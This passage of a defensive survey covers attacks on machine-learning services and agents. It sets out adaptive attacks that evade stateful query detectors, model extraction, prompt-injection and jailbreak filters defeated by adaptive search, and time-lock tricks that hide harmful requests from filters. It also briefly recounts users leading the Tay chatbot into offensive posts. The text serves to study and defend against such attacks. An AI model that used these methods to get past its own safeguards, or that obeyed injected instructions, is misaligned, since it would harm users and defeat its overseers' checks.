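NES, a gradient-estimation attack, can need far more queries when the model returns only labels instead of scores. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that NES typically needs about 900 queries per CIFAR-10 picture with scores. When Chen and colleagues gave the attack only labels, it needed 325,200 on average. In both tests, the attack had to produce a wrong label chosen in advance and could change each colour value by up to 5% of its range. The two teams used different networks, so the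 ratio of about 360 is only a rough guide.

Returning only labels is therefore an easy workaround, but it inconveniences customers who use the scores to decide when to ask for a human opinion. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) note in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that a company can instead make the scores less precise or add noise to them. If a company returns only labels, attackers can switch to a method better suited to them. The Boundary attack, which Chen and colleagues also tested, needed an average of 14,720 queries without any scores. That is about 16 times as many as NES needed with scores, a much weaker deterrent than 360 times.

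### Rate limits

A rate limit turns a number of queries into a length of time. If an attack needs $N$ queries, the service allows $r$ a day per account, and the attacker has $a$ accounts, then the attack takes

$$\text{days} = \frac{N}{r \times a}$$

At 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 takes 100 days with one account and 10 days with ten. The same limit would have stretched these attacks, which the researchers ran without anything refusing their queries, as follows:

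| Attack | What the model returned | Queries needed | Days with one account | Days with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, Feng and colleagues | Scores | about 900 | 9 | 1 |
| Boundary, Chen and colleagues | Labels | 14,720 | 147 | 15 |
| HopSkipJump, Lee and colleagues | Labels | 20,000–24,000 | 200–240 | 20–24 |
| Boundary, Lee and colleagues | Labels | 30,000–35,000 | 300–350 | 30–35 |
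| NES, Chen and colleagues | Labels | 325,200 | 3,252 (about 9 years) | 325 |

Whether such a limit is practical for honest users depends on how many queries they need. A doctor who uploads a few scans a day would never notice it. A security camera that submits one picture a second needs 86,400 queries a day, and an attacker with that allowance could complete even the longest attack in the table in less than four days.

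An attacker can also get around the limit by opening more accounts. Chen and colleagues suggest making accounts harder to open by linking each one to a credit card or phone number, or by charging a fee. An employer has more control, since each member of staff has one login and can't create more. On a public service, queries are too cheap for their price to deter an attacker. Feng and colleagues found that commercial platforms typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so 10,000 would cost at most $15 at those rates.

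### Detecting a series of similar queries

A service can also look for the pattern that these attacks produce. Each picture may look innocent, but an ordinary customer rarely sends hundreds of nearly identical ones. Researchers call this approach stateful detection because the detector keeps a record of earlier queries and compares new ones with it.

Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2019. They trained a neural network, the encoder $E$, to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar lists even after someone has rotated or shifted one of them. For each new query $x$, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account, $x_1$ to $x_{50}$, and averages their distances from it:

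$$\bar d(x) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert_2$$

If the average falls below a threshold, the service can close the account and clear its record. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause a false alarm if someone submitted them all in random order.

The NES attack set off an average of 6,377 detections before it succeeded, and the Boundary attack set off 288. Both still succeeded on every picture, so the detector stops an attack only if the attacker runs out of accounts. Both attacks averaged one detection per 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag an attack, so it could hardly react sooner, but an attacker can still make about 50 undetected queries from each new account.

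Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by rotating, cropping, brightening or otherwise altering every picture before sending it. They hoped that the model would still give the same answer but the detector would miss the resemblance between pictures. The NES attack still set off at least a hundred detections on average, and some kinds of alteration made it fail altogether.

A hundred accounts is a lot for a casual attacker, but later attacks needed far fewer. In 2023, Feng and colleagues attacked the same detector with six methods and succeeded on 98% to 100% of pictures, using between 2 and 21 accounts. They didn't need to evade the detector, because their attacks took only 67 to 1,063 queries on average, including about 50 to find out that the service was banning accounts. At about 50 queries per account, an attack that takes 67 queries needs two accounts. Some of these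 attacks had an easier goal than those of 2019, since any wrong label counted as a success.

*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector designed to remove the advantage of having many accounts. According to the paper, the earlier detector caught only a small share of the queries in an attack because it started over after each detection. Blacklight keeps one record for all accounts and refuses suspicious queries instead of banning the sender. It rounds off the colour values in a picture, hashes many small segments and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. If enough of a new fingerprint matches an old one, the service refuses the query.

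The record can't grow forever, so the service empties it about once a day. Blacklight's designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack. Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against Blacklight, and none succeeded on any picture.

### Adaptive attacks on the detectors

Each refusal, however, gives the attacker information. It shows that a query was too similar to an earlier one, while an answer shows that it was different enough. Feng and colleagues built an adaptive attack on this. It first spends some queries on finding out roughly how different they have to be, then keeps them just different enough while it searches for a wrong answer. They added this to the same six attacks and tried each on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures protected by Blacklight:

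| Attack | What the model returned | Success rate, standard | Success rate, adaptive | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | Labels | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | Labels | 0% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | Labels | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |

These results are bad for the other workarounds too. SurFree succeeds on four pictures in five without using the model's scores, and at 100 queries a day it would usually need only two days and one account. Any wrong label counts as a success for SurFree, but an attacker who wants a particular one could use QEBA, which would take 13 days with one account and less than two with ten.

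The larger pictures in ImageNet were harder to attack. QEBA succeeded against Blacklight only half the time, and its successful attacks needed an average of 37,924 queries. But NES succeeded on all 100 pictures, with an average of 10,551 queries. Feng and colleagues tested four detectors, including one that protects a malware classifier for industrial equipment, and found at least one attack against each that succeeded about 99% of the time or more. The extra queries cost the attacker from less than $1 to about $18 per adversarial example.

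Making Blacklight stricter by lowering the resemblance needed for a refusal raised false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million ordinary pictures. On a service that handles a million honest queries a day, that would mean 9,000 wrongful refusals instead of 2,000. All the attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time because they adjusted to the new setting. Replacing the fingerprints with two other well-known kinds did not help either.

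Chen and colleagues suggested that a service wait for a random number of further queries before banning an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query exposed the attack. This would make the detector harder to study, but the service would have to answer more of the attacker's queries before the ban.

### A detector from 2026

The detectors described so far compare pictures and ignore the order in which they arrive. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes two weaknesses to comparing each new query with earlier ones individually. Harmless queries can resemble each other by chance, and an adaptive attacker can keep every pair of queries different enough to avoid detection. A fixed security camera is an obvious source of false alarms because it sends almost the same picture all day.

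Lee and colleagues add a second test that uses the order of the queries. Their detector first groups similar queries, using secret random values so that an attacker can't easily work out what counts as similar. It then tracks how the model's confidence in the label it gave the first picture changes over the group. They expect harmless camera pictures to show no pattern from one to the next. In an attack, the confidence tends to drift because the attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers. The detector checks for this with the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test of whether values in a sequence depend on earlier ones. The service can run this test on its own scores even if it returns only labels to users.

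Lee and colleagues tested the detector on 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones from each of two datasets, with 50 pictures per sequence. It flagged all the attacks and none of the harmless sequences. Blacklight also flagged all the attacks, but it flagged at least 96% of the camera sequences too. When they tuned Blacklight to stop the false alarms, it missed about half the attacks. The new detector is an improvement for anyone who runs cameras, though fading light at dusk or a car driving slowly towards the camera might also produce a steady drift in confidence.

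The evidence that the new detector resists adaptive attacks is much weaker. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary against the first stage of their detector, allowing 50,000 queries per picture, and neither succeeded once. But their versions also failed completely against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had success rates of 82% and 98%. The query limit can't explain this, since the earlier attacks needed only 1,615 and 3,302 queries on average. The attacks in the 2026 test were probably weaker than the originals, at least on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time.

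The test also used only 20 pictures from each dataset. An attack that works one time in ten would fail on all 20 about 12% of the time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could still succeed, but argue that it would need many more queries or so much added noise that it would defeat its own purpose. They may be right, but someone other than the designers should try to break the detector before a company relies on it.

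### Copies and substitutes

Some attackers want a copy of the model, either to avoid paying for it or to prepare attacks in private. In model extraction, the attacker collects the model's answers to many queries and trains a clone to imitate them. A large retailer told Kumar and colleagues that it worried that someone might reverse-engineer its proprietary algorithm this way.

Rate limits help here because they restrict how many examples the clone can learn from. Stateful detection can help too. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that some extraction attacks make each new query by slightly altering an earlier one, which produces the same suspicious pattern. An attacker who already has a large, varied collection of pictures could send those instead, which would look much more like ordinary use.

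The attacker may not need a clone, because an adversarial example made for one model often works on another that does the same job, even if the two were trained on different data. The attacker can therefore train a substitute model, prepare the input against it with full access, and send only the finished input to the real one. These transfer attacks don't always succeed, but Chen and colleagues call them surprisingly effective and say that their detector can't detect them. Even a limit of one query a day would let the input through, and a stateful detector would have no earlier queries to compare it with.

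Lee and colleagues note that a good substitute model needs training data that closely resembles the target's, and that imitating a model trained on a large, complicated dataset takes a lot of computation. Keeping the target's training data and design secret probably makes a substitute harder to build, but secrecy helps less if the company built its model from a public one, because the attacker can download that public model too.

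Chen and colleagues recommend combining stateful detection with adversarial training on examples prepared against several other models. The training makes transfer attacks less likely to succeed, and the detector counters attackers who turn to repeated queries instead. Authentication also helps against a prepared input, since an attacker who can't log in has to find another way to submit it.

### Restricted release and withdrawal

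A developer can withdraw a model that it finds the public is misusing, or let fewer people use it. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to the public on Twitter, and took it offline within a day, after users had led it to post racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft said that some users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and that it would bring Tay back only when confident that it could better anticipate such malicious intent.

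Withdrawing a model closes every live path of attack at once, but nobody can use the model any more. Withdrawal counts as a workaround only if the developer intends to bring the model back. Four years after the attack on Tay, a financial technology company told Kumar and colleagues that it feared a similar attack would make its own system recommend inappropriate products.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted access to its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI described the model in *Path to Astra* as its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

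The restriction on Astra mainly addresses how users might misuse the model, whereas the measures above protect models from attackers. Both depend on deciding who may use which functions. Requiring a login is more reliable because a computer can check it mechanically. Refusing advanced requests from everyone else is harder because it requires judging what each user is asking for.

### Hostile content from trusted users

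Authentication shows who submitted an input, but not who wrote it. In the NCSC's example of a tool that scores CVs, the recruiter is authorised to use the model, and the hostile instruction comes from a candidate who has no account. Similarly, a doctor may submit a scan from another clinic, and an office worker may ask an assistant to summarise a stranger's email. A rate limit would not stop an attack in any of these cases, because the adversary needs only one document and a trusted user submits it.

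The trusted-network rule for SMB has a similar gap, but an intruder must first break into a permitted computer to exploit it. An attacker targeting a model with restricted access doesn't need to break in, because a trusted user passes on the hostile content in the normal course of work. A hospital could prevent this by accepting scans only from its own machines, but a recruiter can't restrict sources in the same way because the tool is meant to read what strangers have written.

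## Filtering inputs before the model sees them

An operator who has to accept input from strangers can still filter it before it reaches the model. A filter can transform the input to remove any attack, or detect the attack and reject the input. In a language-model application, it can also mark the prompt to show the model which text is data. Filters are easy to add and stop many careless attacks, but most published filters fail against an attacker who has prepared for them.

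### How the filters work

An attacker has to tune an adversarial example precisely, so compressing an image, blurring it or adding random noise may ruin the attack and still leave the subject recognisable. Smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019, has the best theoretical support. A program makes several noisy copies of the input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) notes that smoothing worked well in experiments on suitable tasks. There is also a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size will not alter the answer, but an attacker may make a larger change.

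Most other transformations have no guarantee and, as CERT/CC warned, fail against an attacker who knows about them. Gluch and Goldwasser report that in 2022 Croce and colleagues tested defences that do extra work on each input. Under adaptive attack, none of them improved on defences that leave the model as it is, and all of them increased the computation needed to run the model.

A detector is usually a smaller model trained on harmless and hostile examples. The application blocks whatever the detector flags. Some detectors read the model's answer instead of, or in addition to, the input, and companies often call both kinds guardrail classifiers. An operator can add a detector without changing the main model, which is useful if another company owns that model. But the detector is also a trained model, so attackers can fool it in the same ways as the main model.

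Marking is specific to language models. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model to concentrate on the trusted part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so the model is less likely to lose track of it. Neither method can force the model to obey, since it still reads the whole prompt as one sequence. Hostile text can therefore imitate the trusted parts, as Wang, Li and colleagues note in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026).

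### No grammar to check against

A virtual patch is also a filter, but it works on messages with a strict format. SMB messages follow a protocol, so a device can check one part of a message to tell whether the sender compressed it. Pictures have no equivalent part to inspect, and any grid of colour values is a valid picture, including an adversarial example. A program can reject damaged files and remove invisible characters from text, and it probably should, but many attacks work without either.

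Hostile text often looks ordinary. "Please copy the finance team into your reply" is harmless from a manager but dangerous from a fraudster who has given their own address as the finance team's. A filter that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases. It would also need information about who wrote the text, what the user wanted and what the agent could do as a result.

A filter also can't reject every instruction it finds in data. Wang and colleagues note that agents often need to follow instructions they find while working, such as those in a project's configuration file. Most benchmarks leave out these tasks, so a defence that suppresses all outside instructions can score well in tests and still be useless to someone whose agent must follow such a file.

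### *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported attacks on 12 recent defences for language models. Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

Some of the defences target prompt injection and others target jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. They take four approaches:

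| Approach | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark or repeat the trusted text, or add wording that a program has optimised to discourage harmful answers |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to flag hostile text |
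| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly does not know about |

Hidden tests check whether untrusted text has taken control of a model. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the untrusted text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the untrusted text must have prompted it.

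Nasr and colleagues used an existing kind of attack, a loop in which an attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to succeeding, keeps the best and uses the results to propose better ones. In the version they used most, a language model wrote the candidates, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. In another version they also retrained the attacking model on its results, and a third used gradients. The last relied on people, with more than 500 participants competing for $20,000 in prizes.

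Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks and encounters text planted by an attacker. The table leaves out MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model, and shows the other seven, each protecting two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini) | Adaptive attack succeeds (Gemini) | Median attempts before success (Gemini) | Adaptive attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
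|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely disrupted ordinary tasks but stopped almost no attacks. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching add almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave them out, but they made hardly any difference on Gemini.

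GPT-5 Mini's results show why tests with fixed attacks are misleading. The fixed attack never succeeded on this model, even without a defence, so any of the defences would have appeared perfect. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model. GPT-5 Mini also did better than Gemini with every defence in the table, which suggests that the choice of model can matter at least as much as the choice of filter. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the attack success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

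The trained defences did no better. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. On other benchmarks, the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks, without searching for new ones at each step, also failed.

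Keeping the design secret didn't protect the other two defences. Against Data Sentinel, the attack made the model do a different task from the one its user had set, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as on an undefended model. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time on another model, Llama 3.3, without any information about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attack a full description of MELON, its success rate reached 95%.

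People did better than the automated search, partly because hundreds of them were competing against a single run of the program. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

An operator could take away some of the attackers' advantages. The automated search received the detector's confidence score and verdict, and a real service can hide both. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox may not see any response. But if the victim uses a commercial assistant, the attacker can open an account with it and practise there. The rate limits discussed earlier would barely slow this down, since the median successful attack on Gemini took at most 46 attempts.

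### False alarms and repeated attempts

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one item in 100,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Ten million items then include 100 hostile ones, of which it catches 99. It also flags 99,999 harmless items, or about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. If $h$ is the hostile share, $c$ the share of hostile items caught and $f$ the share of harmless items flagged, then

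$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{(1-h)\,f}{h\,c} = \frac{0.99999 \times 0.01}{0.00001 \times 0.99} \approx 1{,}010$$

A person who has to check each alarm will soon stop paying attention. To cut false alarms to one per true alarm, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless items.

A second detector that examines only what the first one flagged would reduce false alarms to about ten for each true one, if it were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. But the attacker would then need to fool only one of the two detectors. If the operator instead blocks whatever either detector flags, the attacker has to fool both, but there are nearly twice as many false alarms as with one detector. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks got past combinations of detectors as well.

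Persistence also favours the attacker. If each attempt gets through with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. One per cent is realistic for a first attempt. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios, and between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first turn. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, only 0.2% of submissions got past Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, but that was enough to defeat it. At that rate, about 350 attempts give an attacker an even chance of success.

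Real attempts aren't independent. If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending that text achieves nothing, but an attacker who learns from each failure should succeed more often than the formula predicts.

An operator could close an account after one alarm, so an attacker would need about 100 accounts on average. But some honest customers would also lose their accounts. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, a customer who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of losing the account.

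### Filters in production

Anthropic has the best published results for a filter in commercial use. Its system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), protects its models against jailbreaks. Its engineers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, and use it to generate artificial training examples. They train one classifier to check inputs and another to check the answer as the model writes it. The input classifier also screens for attempts to get around the output classifier.

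*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer version. The older system judged each answer in isolation, which attackers could exploit, so the new one reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. Classifiers that need little computation screen all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more. The system also uses linear probes, very simple classifiers that read the model's internal values. These changes cut the computation to a fortieth of what the new conversation-reading classifier would need on its own.

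On real traffic, the new system refused 0.05% of requests. Even if every refusal was a mistake, that is one-twentieth the false-alarm rate of the 1% detector above. If one item in 100,000 is hostile and the system catches 99% of them, there would still be about 50 false alarms for each true one. That is tolerable if users only have to rephrase a question occasionally, but it would be more serious if the filter silently discarded customers' emails.

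Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system. Perez and Sharma report that no attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is much better evidence than a test with a fixed list of attacks would provide, because the testers could adapt. However, the developers ran the evaluation themselves, and the result does not rule out an attack that extracts detailed answers to some of the eight questions.

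There is less reason to expect filters to succeed against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. A jailbreak filter can look for a dangerous subject in the answer, however the user phrased the question, but an injected instruction may ask the agent to do something it does every day, such as sending an email. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and found that none combined strong security with usefulness and speed. Those that worked on the text alone were efficient but gave no robust protection against sophisticated attacks.

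### Theoretical limits

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models a perfect filter is impossible even in principle. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a form of encryption in which anyone can seal a message quickly but opening it takes a long computation.

An attacker seals a harmful request in such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The puzzle can be hidden this way because there are many innocent prompts, and the choice among them can carry a message. The model does enough computation to open the puzzle, then follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

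The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough and that the filter is significantly faster than the model. The filter's designers may query the model while building the filter, but they can't use the model's internals once the filter is running. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that a model with this weakness can exist. The proof uses a model contrived to solve hidden puzzles, which no ordinary model is built to do.

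Ball and colleagues also show that:

- If the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, even a much slower filter fails. This assumes only that standard kinds of encryption are secure.
- A filter on the model's output can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, when it is hard to judge whether an answer is harmful.
- A filter that rewrites prompts can fail if a hidden watermark could survive the kinds of edit it makes.

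Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This goes further than their theorems, which do not rule out a good filter for a particular model. They defend contrived proofs by citing a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

A simple version of Ball and colleagues' argument is that a large model can read text in unusual languages and encodings that a small filter may not understand. The automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* tried many of these. The operator could use a filter as capable as the model, but they object that the operator might then as well use the filter in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. That objection is less convincing for prompt injection, because a filter with no tools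 can do less harm when an attacker fools it. Such a filter would still roughly double the cost of running the system. Anthropic's linear probes are a cheaper way to narrow the gap between filter and model, and the main theorem does not cover them because they read the model's internals.

Gluch and Goldwasser ask whether a defender has to recognise an attack in order to withstand it. They use "mitigation" more narrowly than CERT/CC, to mean producing a correct answer despite the attack. In their set-up, a trainer builds a model $f$ and gives it to an attacker, who returns an input $x$. A defence by detection outputs only a flag $b$, which is 1 if the input looks hostile. A defence by mitigation outputs a flag and a new answer $y$.

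Both defences must start from an accurate model, and both must rarely flag ordinary inputs. They differ in what has to hold for hostile ones, with high probability:

$$\text{detection: } f(x) \text{ is correct or } b = 1$$

$$\text{mitigation: } y \text{ is correct or } b = 1$$

For classifiers, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A defender with a reliable detector can return the model's answer whenever the detector raises no flag. A defender with a reliable mitigation can compare its answer with the model's and flag any disagreement, since only one label can be right. So if detection is impossible for some classifier, transforming its inputs can't provide a reliable mitigation either.

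The second half of that argument fails for models that generate text or pictures, because two different answers can both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The questions vary in difficulty, and a correct answer to one question is itself a harder question. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until one is slightly too hard for the model. Encryption hides the difficulty of half the questions, so a detector can't identify that question as unusual.

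The defender can still answer it by learning from about $\sqrt{K}$ new examples, where $K$ is the number used in training. For a model trained on a million examples, that is roughly a thousand. The proof assumes an honest trainer who has not hidden a backdoor in the model, and it relies on three advanced cryptographic tools. The task is also artificial, and nobody has shown that answering emails or summarising documents resembles it. Still, the result gives designers a reason to look for ways to produce safe answers without first recognising every attack.

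### What filters are good for

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are relatively easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. On Gemini, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to zero. Many real attacks probably resemble the fixed attack more than the adaptive one, because the attackers copy a text that worked elsewhere and send it to thousands of people.

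Filters also make attacks take longer. With PIGuard, the median successful attack on Gemini needed 46 attempts instead of 13. This wouldn't stop a determined attacker, and Nasr and colleagues do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day. They wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken at all, so they allowed a generous budget. An operator with little worth stealing may reasonably care more about how much effort an attack takes than whether one is possible.

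The strongest practical argument for a filter is that the operator can update it without changing the main model. *Rapid Response* (2024) tests five ways to do this after a new jailbreak appears. In each, a program takes a few observed examples of the jailbreak and generates many similar ones. The simplest method writes text-matching rules from these examples, and another uses them to retrain the filter, a publicly available model called Llama Guard 2. The tests covered three language models.

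Several of the methods substantially reduced the success of the new jailbreaks, and they tended to work better with more examples. Retraining the filter reduced successful attacks the most, both for the jailbreaks it was trained on and for unfamiliar variants. It also had the least effect on harmless requests, partly because the researchers adjusted the filter's threshold to keep its refusal rate unchanged. With Anthropic's system, engineers can respond to a new threat by revising the constitution and generating new training data from it.

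A rapid update to the filter protects only the targets that an attack reaches after someone has noticed it. A jailbreak that spreads on public forums is easy to notice, but a hostile instruction in one supplier's invoice may work on the only company that receives it, and nobody may ever report it to the filter's maintainers.

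## Separating untrusted content from an agent's decisions

An agent can safely read an invoice containing malicious instructions if nothing in the invoice can change what the agent does next. Several designs aim for this by splitting the agent into one part that chooses the actions and never reads untrusted content, and another that reads the content but can't act. With this split, the operator doesn't need a filter that recognises every attack. The approach works well when the user's request determines which steps to take, and much less well when the agent has to learn the steps from the untrusted content.

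### The Dual LLM pattern

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe its three components. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and can use tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. An orchestrator, ordinary software with no language model, makes the tool calls and passes material between the two models.

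Suppose the agent has to find an email address on a web page and write to it:

1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the address.
2. The orchestrator stores the answer under a name, such as `ADDRESS`, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks the orchestrator to send an email to `ADDRESS`.
4. The orchestrator puts the stored text in place of the name as it sends the email.

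If the page contains a hostile instruction, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only return a false answer. The privileged model never receives that answer, so an instruction hidden in it has no effect. This design resembles the parameterised query that fixed SQL injection. Both language models can still treat data as instructions, but no hostile data reaches the one with the tools.

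Because the privileged model doesn't receive the untrusted content, it can't detect that the "address" is actually three paragraphs of text, or choose its next step based on the page's contents. A designer can relax this restriction by passing it answers of a limited type, such as a number, once ordinary software has checked that the answer is a number.

### The property behind the designs

Let $t$ be the user's trusted request, $u$ the untrusted content that the agent meets while working on it, and $A(t,u)$ the sequence of actions the agent takes. The designs try to ensure that, for any two versions of the untrusted content,

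$$A(t,u) = A(t,u')$$

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee non-interference. Whoever writes $u$ cannot influence the actions, however persuasive the text is. An ordinary agent, which reads everything into one prompt, violates non-interference whenever a planted instruction succeeds.

The simplest way to separate untrusted content from an agent's decisions is to fix the list of actions before the agent reads any of that content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the plan-then-execute pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant plans two actions, reading the calendar and emailing John. A hostile calendar entry can't add an action or redirect the email, because the assistant fixed the actions and John's address before reading the calendar. But the entry can still insert any text into the body of the email.

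The guarantee depends on what counts as an action. The schedule example satisfies the property if $A$ lists only the tools and their order, but violates it if $A$ also includes the text passed to each tool. Any useful version of the example would violate it in the second case, because the text of a schedule email has to depend on the calendar.

The property also assumes that the request itself is trustworthy. A user may paste in text copied from an attacker's website, or may be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. Their remedy is to turn the request into a database query, then delete the request before the model writes its reply from the results. This blocks the trick, but the reply also can't take into account anything legitimate in the request that the query didn't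 capture.

Some tasks cannot be solved by a fixed sequence of actions. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Summarising the latest three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data independent, but adding any meeting requested in those emails to the calendar is not, because the actions depend on what the emails contain.

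Costa and colleagues classified all 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks that Nasr and colleagues also used. By their percentages, 77 tasks are data independent, although 51 of those need a quarantined model to process some text. The other 20, which depend on the data, are rare among the travel and general office tasks but make up more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks (Slack is a workplace messaging service).

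### CaMeL and the need for a policy check

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the Dual LLM pattern. The privileged model writes a whole program from the user's request, and an interpreter (ordinary software that runs programs line by line) executes it. The interpreter also labels every value and checks the labels before each tool call.

Suppose a user writes, "Send the budget to Priya. Her address is in the meeting notes." The privileged model has seen neither file, and it might write this:

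```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = extract("Priya's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The second line calls the quarantined model, which can only return text. A hostile sentence in the notes can't add a fifth line or change which file is used, so the sequence of actions is the same whatever the notes contain.

Suppose an attacker who can edit the notes replaces Priya's address with their own. The quarantined model correctly returns the address in the notes, and the program carries out the same four actions as before, but the budget goes to the attacker. Fixing the sequence prevents the attacker from changing which actions the program takes, but not the values used in them.

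The labels are there to close this gap. According to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, each label in CaMeL records where a value came from and who may read it. Security researchers have long used the same approach, information-flow control, in ordinary software. Costa and colleagues give the rules for combining labels. If $W(x)$ is the set of people who could have written $x$, and $R(x)$ the set of people who may read it, then a value $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ has

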